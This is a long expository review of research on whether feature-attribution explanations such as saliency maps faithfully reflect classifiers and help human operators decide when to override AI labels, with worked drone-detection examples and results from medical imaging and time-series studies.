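*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the two kinds of case that weaken the evidence. Some wrong labels have plausible explanations (the 4 with normal maps), and some correct labels have bad ones (the 18 with odd maps).

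The size of the clue is the likelihood ratio, here 60/20 = 3, well short of the 9 needed in a two-way choice with equal costs. More generally, let π be the system's error rate and r the harm of accepting a wrong label divided by the harm of a needless override. Overriding pays when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / (π × r).

The next table applies this to the 100 tracks, counting a needless override as one unit of harm.

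| r | Likelihood ratio needed | Harm if operator accepts all | Harm if operator overrides odd maps only | Harm if operator overrides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | **10** | 22 | 90 |
| 2 | 4.5 | **20** | 26 | 90 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 50 | **38** | 90 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | **54** | 90 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 200 | 98 | **90** |

The map should change the decision only when r is between 3 and 18. The operator does best to accept every label when r is below 3 and to override every label when r is above 18.

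The ratio r also depends on the label. Wrongly accepting "harmless" could let a bomb through, while wrongly overriding it might only mean responding to a gull, so r is high. For "hostile", the harms are reversed and r is low. The same odd map could therefore justify overriding "harmless" but not "hostile".

An odd map is a weaker reason to override a more accurate system. If only 1% of labels are wrong, an equally informative odd map raises the probability that the label is wrong to about 3%. If wrongly overriding a label and wrongly accepting one are equally bad, an odd map would have to be 99 times as likely with a wrong label as with a correct one to justify an override.

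One good reply to this arithmetic is that operators rarely have only the map. If the camera also shows something four times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, the combined ratio is 3 × 4 = 12, which is enough to justify an override if the two kinds of error are equally bad. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the two clues are independent given whether the label is right, and haze could easily produce both an odd map and a misleading picture.

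The second reply is that operators can often do something less drastic than overriding, such as zooming in. Checking the 24 tracks with odd maps would cover 6 of the 10 errors, whereas checking 24 tracks at random would cover 2.4 on average. Checking seems a more promising use of a weak clue than overriding, if there is time.

### What an attribution reveals about the model

An operator who calls a feature attribution map odd is assuming that it shows what the model relied on. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can't guarantee this.

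Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the average score over the reference inputs. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Occlusion isn't complete, since its attributions in the earlier example with two agreeing sensors added up to 0.1 rather than 0.9.

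The user wants to know how the score would change if one feature moved within some range around its actual value. Would "hostile" become less likely if the radar return were a bit weaker? The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The reference inputs include values of the feature outside that range.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to contain every behaviour the user is trying to tell apart, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

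Now take any rule for deciding between two possible behaviours from the attribution alone. Its success rate on each behaviour, in the worst case over models, satisfies

success rate on behaviour A + success rate on behaviour B ≤ 1.

A coin toss already reaches 1.

Two classifiers that use a single radar reading can have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in that reading. Suppose both score 0.1 at a reference reading of 0 and 0.9 at the actual reading of 0.6. Completeness requires both attributions to be 0.8, the difference between the two scores, so the operator sees the same bar for both. But at 0.6, the first classifier's score may be rising as the reading increases, while the second's is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model exists for every pairing of an attribution value with a local behaviour.

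To examine whether such worst cases are rare, the researchers analysed a family of simple curved models with a randomly drawn coefficient. They proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

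The theorem doesn't rule out every useful explanation. Most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly, and gradients reliably describe the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, but that doesn't show they are reliable. Extra knowledge about the data or the training could also rule out the models that cause attributions to fail. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but proved a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This is encouraging for displays that treat a whole sensor as a unit, since radar and camera readings of the same object are usually correlated.

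Software can also skip attribution and query the model directly. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels. At 35 runs a second, the speed of Digital Shield's detector, that would take nine and a half minutes. A narrower question, such as whether the label would still be "hostile" if an empty sky replaced the camera input, takes only one extra run.

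The theorem also doesn't stop an operator from learning by experience. Operators mainly need to know whether the label is wrong, and for a particular classifier, odd maps might accompany errors three times as often as correct labels, even if nobody can say what the maps reveal about the model. But an update could make what the operator has learned unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and rank every feature. This result concerns importance across many cases, so it has little bearing on a single map, but it is a reason to recheck any rule of thumb after retraining.

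### Verification and the time budget

Fok and Weld think an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They consider the search for faithful explanations mostly irrelevant to individual decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used a maze task in experiments on the effort and benefits of checking an AI. The AI states whether a path leads to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the display also highlights the path, the person can trace it quickly and has to solve the maze only if the path runs into a wall.

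Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did, but also when given only a recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves after the results were published, so the results could have influenced their judgments. The explanations in the five verifiable cases were written rationales or maze paths, and none was an attribution over sensor data.

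An explanation can also help an operator confirm a recommendation without being able to refute it. If a highlighted path through a maze hits a wall, the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a heatmap over the rotor arms shows the operator where to look for rotors, and finding them supports "drone". If the heatmap is over the cloud instead, it discredits the model's reason, but the operator still doesn't know what the object is.

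Under a deadline T, the operator has to fit everything into

t(read) + t(check) + t(act) ≤ T.

In a hypothetical case, an operator has ten seconds to respond and needs seven to classify the object from scratch and two to act, for a total of nine. With a map, the operator spends two seconds reading it, three checking the highlighted spot and two acting, for a total of seven. The map saves two seconds if the check settles the matter. If it doesn't, the operator still has to classify the object from scratch, which brings the total to fourteen seconds. The operator then misses the deadline, although an independent judgment without the map would have met it.

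If the check settles a share s of cases, the explanation saves time on average only when

s × t(classify) > t(read) + t(check).

Here s has to exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Even then, the other cases miss the deadline unless the operator gives up on classifying them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help, because an explanation can be correlated with errors without revealing the answer. The odd heatmap, for example, doesn't let the operator verify the recommendation, but it raises the estimated chance that the recommendation is wrong from 10% to 25%. Using such a hint takes only the two seconds needed to read it, which suits a short deadline. But the operator has to know roughly how strongly the hint predicts an error, and learning that takes feedback on many earlier cases. For an operator new to the system, Fok and Weld's account seems closer to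 the truth.

Their argument also implies that faithfulness matters less when the operator checks the evidence an explanation points to. A box around the rotors can help even if the classifier relied on the cloud, as long as the operator looks inside the box and sees rotors. Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but unfaithful explanations applies to an operator who sees the box but doesn't check what is in it, which is presumably more common under a deadline.

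### Measuring the value of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. They define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the gain an ideal decision-maker gets from the inputs, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. It depends on the task and sets a ceiling for any explanation.
- The human-complementary value is the gain still available after accounting for the information in people's unaided decisions.
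- The behavioural value is the actual difference in people's performance with and without the explanation.

They applied the first two to the decision whether to order a biopsy, using chest X-rays and decisions they inferred from radiologists' reports. The ceiling was about 0.12, or 25% above the baseline payoff. LIME and SHAP explanations on their own captured only a small part of it, less than examples of similar patients did, and none of the explanations added much to the radiologists' decisions. Any large benefit would have to come from helping doctors get more information from the X-ray.

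In their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with explaining the model. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people lacked, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

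If explanations mostly repeat what people already know, a designer could instead highlight what people are missing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of SHAP that scores each feature by how much it contributes to the part of the prediction's value that people's decisions don't already capture.

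In one test, 421 people estimated house prices, first on their own and then with an AI. Their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone, by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP values added, and by 6.94 with both SHAP values and the new highlights added.

The experiment made success fairly likely because the researchers disguised two features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use information the participants couldn't interpret. The participants had no deadline, and the study measured average price error, so the result doesn't show that the highlights helped anyone reject a bad prediction. They may only have shown people when to defer. An operator could benefit in the same way from a highlight on a radar frequency pattern that the camera can't show.

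Behavioural value can also change as people get used to a system. A benefit measured in a first session could shrink as operators grow complacent or tired of alerts, or increase as they learn when the system fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes.

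### When people and AI outperform either alone

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when a person with an AI is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, which they call synergy. The simplest version assumes that when the person's first judgment matches the AI's, the final decision doesn't change. Synergy then requires two things:

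- When the person sticks to their own judgment against the AI, they are right more often than wrong.
- When the person switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

The first condition is necessary because each correct override adds one correct decision to the AI's total and each needless override removes one. The team therefore beats the AI only if correct overrides outnumber needless ones. For example, the drone operator who saw only the label made three more needless overrides than correct ones, and so made three fewer correct decisions than the AI alone would have.

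Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. The table uses their counts, and its last two columns show RSR and RAIR.

| Dataset | Correct overrides | Needless overrides | Synergy | Kept right answer against wrong AI | Switched to right AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 | 238 | No | 91% | 16% |
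| Heart ECG | 71 | 102 | No | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 410 | 649 | No | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 | 350 | No | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 494 | 345 | Yes | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 954 | 251 | Yes | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-ray | 45 | 9 | Yes | 90% | 81% |

In the four datasets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. The doctors kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted its help in at most 41% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. Campagner and colleagues describe these cases as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the doctors relied on the AI too little. An explanation that merely persuaded them to accept more advice could have raised their accuracy.

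Campagner and colleagues prefer explanations that show how reliable a particular output is, because they worry that persuasive ones increase deference. But a persuasive explanation can still meet both of their conditions. The one in the drone example does, because the operator makes 91 correct decisions with it, compared with 90 for the system and 80 for the operator alone, even though the operator still accepts most of the system's errors.

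The conditions compare the team with the AI alone and with the person alone. But a designer choosing a display has to compare the explanation with the bare label, and here the bare label is better whenever r is greater than 2.

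## Computer tests of whether attributions reflect the model

Engineers can test on a computer whether a heatmap reflects the model, but they have no correct heatmap to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to the model wouldn't need to estimate them. Engineers therefore test heatmaps indirectly, either by damaging the model or its inputs and seeing what changes, or by training a model to rely on something they chose.

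### Randomising the model

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If an engineer replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained new networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels. Maps from these networks should differ from maps of networks trained on the correct labels.

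Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a model. Such a map could look convincing on an image of a drone just by tracing the drone's edges.

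The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels stayed similar if they ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. A display that shows absolute values would therefore hide most of the change.

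*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient. A method that produced random attributions would pass, because its output would change every time.

An apparent failure can also mislead, because cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, yet the tenth of the image that each map ranked most important overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on the randomisation technique. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work by Binder and colleagues showing that some of the input's structure survives when researchers randomise from the output downwards, which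 can keep similarity scores high.

### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, software replaces pixels in the order a map ranks them, starting with the highest, and records the model's score at each step. If the highest-ranked pixels matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. A good result on either test shows that the highlighted pixels affect the output, which a randomisation test can't show.

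Both tests share the problem of choosing a reference input to replace the missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking of methods changed with the reference input. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model.

For example, suppose a score equals the radar reading plus three times the camera reading, and the readings are 0.9 and 0.2. Setting the radar to zero lowers the score by 0.9, and setting the camera to zero lowers it by 0.6, so a map that ranks the radar first does best. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to each reading, the camera noise changes the score three times as much as the radar noise, so a gradient map, which ranks the camera first, does best. Both maps describe the model correctly, but the first shows how much each reading contributed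 to the score, and the gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each reading.

Picard and colleagues found insertion rankings more stable, but for the poor reason that methods earned 80% of their insertion score on images very unlike those the model had been trained to recognise.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed how much the choice of replacement for deleted patches can matter with medical images. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted patches of 116 test scans by painting them black or white, or by filling them with the scan's lowest intensity. They also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the model's calculations but works only for transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. The table gives the area under the deletion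 curve for a random deletion order and three of the seven attribution methods, where lower is better.

| | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods clearly did much better than chance when tested with attention masking, but not when tested with black patches. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches were so unlike a normal scan that they disrupted the model wherever they appeared. The differences between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, are too small to show which is better.

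When the researchers averaged each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Much of its advantage therefore came from information specific to one diagnosis, which is what a doctor needs when deciding whether to reject "malignant". The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly. The maps can still be faithful to the model, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

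After engineers choose what to substitute for removed features, they still have to decide what to measure. They can remove the features that an explanation names and measure how far the model's score falls, or keep only those features and measure how much of the score remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

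Suppose, for example, that a drone alarm's score is the higher of its radar and camera scores, both 0.6, plus 0.3 from radio monitoring, for a total of 0.9. One explanation attributes the alarm to the radar and another to the radio monitoring.

| Explanation names | Score without that sensor | Score with only that sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Radio | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Removing the radio lowers the score more, but the radar alone preserves more of it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that designers must justify their choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose. An operator who suspects that the radar is faulty needs to know whether the alarm would persist without it, so the removal test suits that case better.

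### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy lost in a deletion test comes from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information had survived.

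A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) replaces the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains new networks on the altered images. If accuracy falls further than it does after random replacement, those pixels were probably informative. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random replacement, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

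Gradients had therefore passed one test from 2018 and failed another. The results are compatible, because a map can depend on the weights without picking out the most informative pixels. ROAR also evaluates a newly trained network, which may use features that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes a variant, ROAD, that needs no retraining and uses 99% less computation.

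Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic flaw. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78 of 81. The shape of the deleted area seems to be responsible. The researchers deleted half of each bird photograph in two random patterns, neither of which used the model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one rectangle.

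This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, so the two may have scored better partly because of the shape of their maps.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a model to rely on a feature they choose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images made the model predict that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models that did not rely on the shortcut.

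When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, attribution maps from models that relied on the tag highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical, these maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on hand X-rays for similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone. But maps from normal models also highlighted the tag, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. For gradient maps of dogs, the normal model scored higher than the model that relied on the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71, so someone who saw the tag highlighted in those maps couldn't have told which model produced them. Maps of images without the tag didn't reveal that a model relied on it, and every method performed poorly on the blurred background.

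The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. For the model with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. It stayed at 3 when participants with the maps were also warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only when participants had both the warning and a method that tests for concepts the user names. SmoothGrad may have made people more cautious, but it didn't lead them to reject the model.

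*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure that applies to all types of explanation, and argues that some types may detect unknown shortcuts.

A planted shortcut is also artificial. The ideal map attributes the output entirely to the tag, but the model may still use other parts of the image, so a faithful map can lose points. A compact tag that almost controls the output is easier to find than most real shortcuts would be. The cloud behind a drone is more like the blurred background, and an operator wouldn't know to look for it. The false alarms also matter for overrides, because a map that highlights a cloud the model ignored could lead an operator to reject a correct label.

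### Disagreement between methods and between scores

Engineers who distrust one explanation method may compare several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared the features each method ranked highest, along with their order and signs. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

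LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a correlation of 0.90. The two methods work in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. When data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations in a follow-up survey, 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make displays more consistent, but the methods could still all be wrong.

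Saliency maps that score well on computed measures aren't necessarily useful to people either. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation using seven mathematical measures and a study with 166 participants. They showed participants maps for three images of a class, then asked them to estimate the classifier's accuracy on that class and predict which of six further images it would classify correctly.

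Guided Backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven measures, including deletion, although it failed the randomisation test in 2018. People's accuracy estimates were best with Grad-CAM, off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Trust didn't differ between the groups. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates among people who saw LIME maps. The differences between methods were small. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

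### Maps that sit on the target

The most intuitive check is whether a map highlights the right object. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared this check with the randomisation test on brain scans. For the first, they recorded how often a map's highest point fell inside a tumour. For the second, they randomised either the model's final classifying layer alone or that layer and many below it, and measured how strongly the resulting maps correlated with the original.

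| | Highest point inside tumour | Correlation, final layer randomised | Correlation, deeper layers also randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 25% | 0.265 | 0.304 |
| LayerCAM | 31% | 0.920 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12% | 1.000 | 0.387 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM (the study's own method) | 43% | 0.280 | 0.362 |

Of the eight existing methods, HiResCAM was the strongest overall, and LayerCAM was the best at placing its highest point on the tumour. Yet LayerCAM's maps hardly changed when the network had lost its ability to classify. Eigen-CAM's maps didn't change at all, because it draws the strongest pattern in the network's feature maps and never uses the final layer. For the same reason, it would produce the same map for "drone" as for "gull" on a drone display.

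The maps from both methods depend on the features the network has learned to detect, but hardly on how it turns those features into a label. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare both methods to edge detectors, which is slightly overstated because the maps did change when the researchers randomised deeper layers.

*FedXCrop* (2026) describes a similar case with photographs of diseased apple leaves. SmoothGrad highlighted the damaged spots more often than Grad-CAM did, but its maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM.

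A map can also be faithful to the model even if it misses the target. Gliomas, a type of brain tumour with blurred edges, often cause swelling around them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that their model may have used that swelling, in which case a faithful map would fall partly outside the tumour and score lower.

A heatmap centred on the drone may therefore show an operator only that the software detected an object there. The operator could probably see the object already, and its presence is no reason to accept the label "hostile".

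Defenders of attribution can reply that the tests have identified methods worth using. Grad-CAM's maps changed with the weights in the 2018 tests, the brain-scan study and the apple-leaf study. They also clearly beat a random order in the breast study once the researchers removed patches properly. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their randomisation tests as checks to run before deployment, when nobody is waiting for a decision. An engineer could use them to rule out LayerCAM or Guided Backpropagation for a display meant to explain labels.

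The engineer would have to repeat the tests on the system's own model and images, because a method's results can differ from one test to another. SmoothGrad, for example, changed substantially in the shuffled-label test of 2018 but partly failed on the apple leaves. Even repeated tests would give averages over many images, while the operator sees the map for one image at a time. Software could rerun the model on that image without the highlighted region, but the result would still depend on what replaced the region.

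## Faithfulness with noise, time series and several sensors

Most of the tests described so far used one clean image at a time. Operators more often work with noisy readings, time series, and several sensors at once, one of which may be broken. All of these make attribution harder. A broken sensor is also the strongest reason to show an attribution, because the operator may know about a fault that the model doesn't account for.

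### Noise

Rain, interference and electronic noise change a sensor's readings slightly from one moment to the next. If the label stays "hostile" while the heatmap jumps from the rotor arms to the cloud, the operator can't tell which map to believe. Researchers measure this instability by changing the input a little and comparing the maps. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, a benchmark for explanations of time series, use two measures. With E(x) for the map of input x, and x̄ for a changed input no further than r from x,

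maximum sensitivity = the largest ‖E(x̄) − E(x)‖

average sensitivity = the mean ‖E(x̄) − E(x)‖.

The maximum measures the largest jump, and the average measures the typical one. Lower values are better for both, and neither is related to an operator's sensitivity, d′. Both assume that the model's output stays about the same when the input changes.

A map can change a lot under that assumption. Suppose the alarm that uses the higher of two sensor scores gets 0.80 from the radar and 0.79 from the camera. Integrated gradients attribute 0.80 to the radar and nothing to the camera. If noise raises the camera's score to 0.81, the alarm score rises by only 0.01, but the attributions switch to nothing for the radar and 0.81 for the camera, a change of 1.14 by the formula above. Shapley values for the radar and camera change by only 0.02, from (0.405, 0.395) to (0.40, 0.41). Neural networks contain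 thousands of similar switches, and a gradient can change abruptly at each one even though the score doesn't.

Deliberate changes can do more damage. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows an attack that adds noise too faint for people to see. In one example, the network still labels the picture "abacus", but the explanation map no longer highlights the abacus.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful, since a method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable, with a sensitivity of zero. If the model is unstable, its map should probably change too. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency maps for time series, therefore recommends evaluating the stability of the map and the model together.

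*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which the noise came as extra inputs. The researchers added columns of random numbers to tables of data, up to ten for every real column, and measured how much of the SHAP credit went to the real ones:

signal mass = Σ |φᵢ| over real features / Σ |φᵢ| over all features.

When the input resembled the training data, most of the credit went to the real columns. When the model was uncertain because it had seen little similar data, much more of the credit went to the random columns. The maps may still have been faithful, since an uncertain model could be using the noise. Either way, they were least reliable at pointing to real evidence in the cases where an operator would most want to check it. Credit on a channel known to carry only noise would be a useful warning, but real displays seldom have a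 channel identified as noise.

Averaging maps over several noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, makes them steadier. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that this also moves the map away from the original one, and that the upper limit on this distance, which the paper calls "fidelity error", grows with the amount of noise added. But the original gradient map is a questionable standard, so a smoothed map could be further from it without describing the model any less accurately.

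Gan and colleagues propose a remedy called MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), which uses medians instead of averages. The software makes ten noisy copies of the input, computes a map for each, and counts how many maps score each feature above a threshold. If a feature's median score were at or below the threshold, nine or more maps would exceed it only about 1% of the time, and eight or more about 5.5% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the software therefore marks a feature as important only when at least nine maps score it above the threshold. It marks features at the other extreme as unimportant and the rest as undecided, so a display can show the uncertainty honestly.

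MeTFA can also average only the middle scores to give a smoothed map. For RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image, this averaging cut the average spread of scores under noise from 0.116 to about 0.05 and changed faithfulness only slightly. Gradients, LIME and IGOS, a slower method, also became much steadier, while ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Gan and colleagues used only images and text, so the gain on radar or a patient's heart trace is unknown.

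The remedy requires ten maps instead of one. For RISE at the researchers' settings, that means 10,000 model runs. Without parallel processing, at the speeds in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, ten gradient maps would take about 0.3 seconds, ten integrated-gradients maps about 5 seconds and ten LIME maps about 15 seconds. An operator with ten seconds would therefore have time to use the remedy with either gradient method, but not with LIME.

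Measuring stability takes longer still, though engineers can do it before anyone uses the system. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with 100 images, 50 changed copies of each and 200 steps per map, or a million passes through the model. The paper suggests estimating the graininess of each map as a substitute that takes less computation, and warns that a cleaner, steadier map isn't necessarily a faithful one.

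### Time series

Highlighting is harder to interpret on a sensor trace than on a photograph, where a bright patch over the rotor arms marks something people recognise. A bright band on a trace marks a stretch of readings, but the model may have relied on a rhythm or a slow drift that doesn't occur at any one moment.

Ismail and colleagues built an early test of this in 2020. They generated series with several sensors and put the informative readings in known places, so they could check saliency maps against the right answer. According to Höllig and colleagues, the work showed that methods borrowed from other kinds of data can't properly separate which sensor mattered from when it mattered. Ismail and colleagues also proposed a fix, temporal saliency rescaling, which scores moments and sensors separately and combines the scores.

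Höllig and colleagues used the same recipe to generate 60 datasets with one sensor and 60 with several, each series 50 readings long. They raised the informative readings by a constant in one class and lowered them in the other, trained two kinds of network, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. They then scored nine attribution methods on rank accuracy and mass accuracy. Rank accuracy is the share of the informative readings that appear among a map's top-ranked readings. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total credit that falls on informative readings.

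Mass accuracy was lower on average, so an operator would tend to see the right readings highlighted along with many wrong ones. Both scores were worse with several sensors than with one. Rescaling didn't reliably help. On single-sensor series, it raised mass accuracy for plain gradients but lowered it for GradientSHAP. No method clearly beat the plain ones.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, found much the same on recorded data. They started from a series of zeros and restored readings in the order a map ranked them, until the network gave its original label for 90% of the 100 test series. The table shows the percentage of readings each method needed, so lower is better.

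| | Heartbeats | Engine noise | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32 | 88 | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 11 | 70 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 9 | 43 | 33 |
| LIME | 8 | 79 | 13 |

Of these four methods, occlusion was the best on engine noise and the worst on gestures. Across all their tests, Mercier and colleagues found that methods like occlusion produced steadier maps while gradient methods produced them faster, so an operator with a deadline has to give up some steadiness or some speed.

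The most thorough tests have used heart traces (electrocardiograms, or ECGs). *Signal or noise?* applied 12 attribution methods to 90 networks and produced more than 1.5 million maps. One test disturbed the 30% of each trace that a map ranked highest and measured how well the networks could still tell the classes apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Performance fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's maps, 0.65 with those from plain gradients and two other methods, and 0.75 with most of the rest. With Grad-CAM's maps, it was still 0.92.

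An engineer who chose Grad-CAM because it had done well on several tests with photographs and scans might get a poor map of a heart trace. But the test may be slightly biased against Grad-CAM. Heartbeats repeat, and Grad-CAM marks broad stretches, so disturbing one stretch could leave the same information intact in the next beat. Disturbing the scattered points that a method like SmoothGrad marks would affect every beat.

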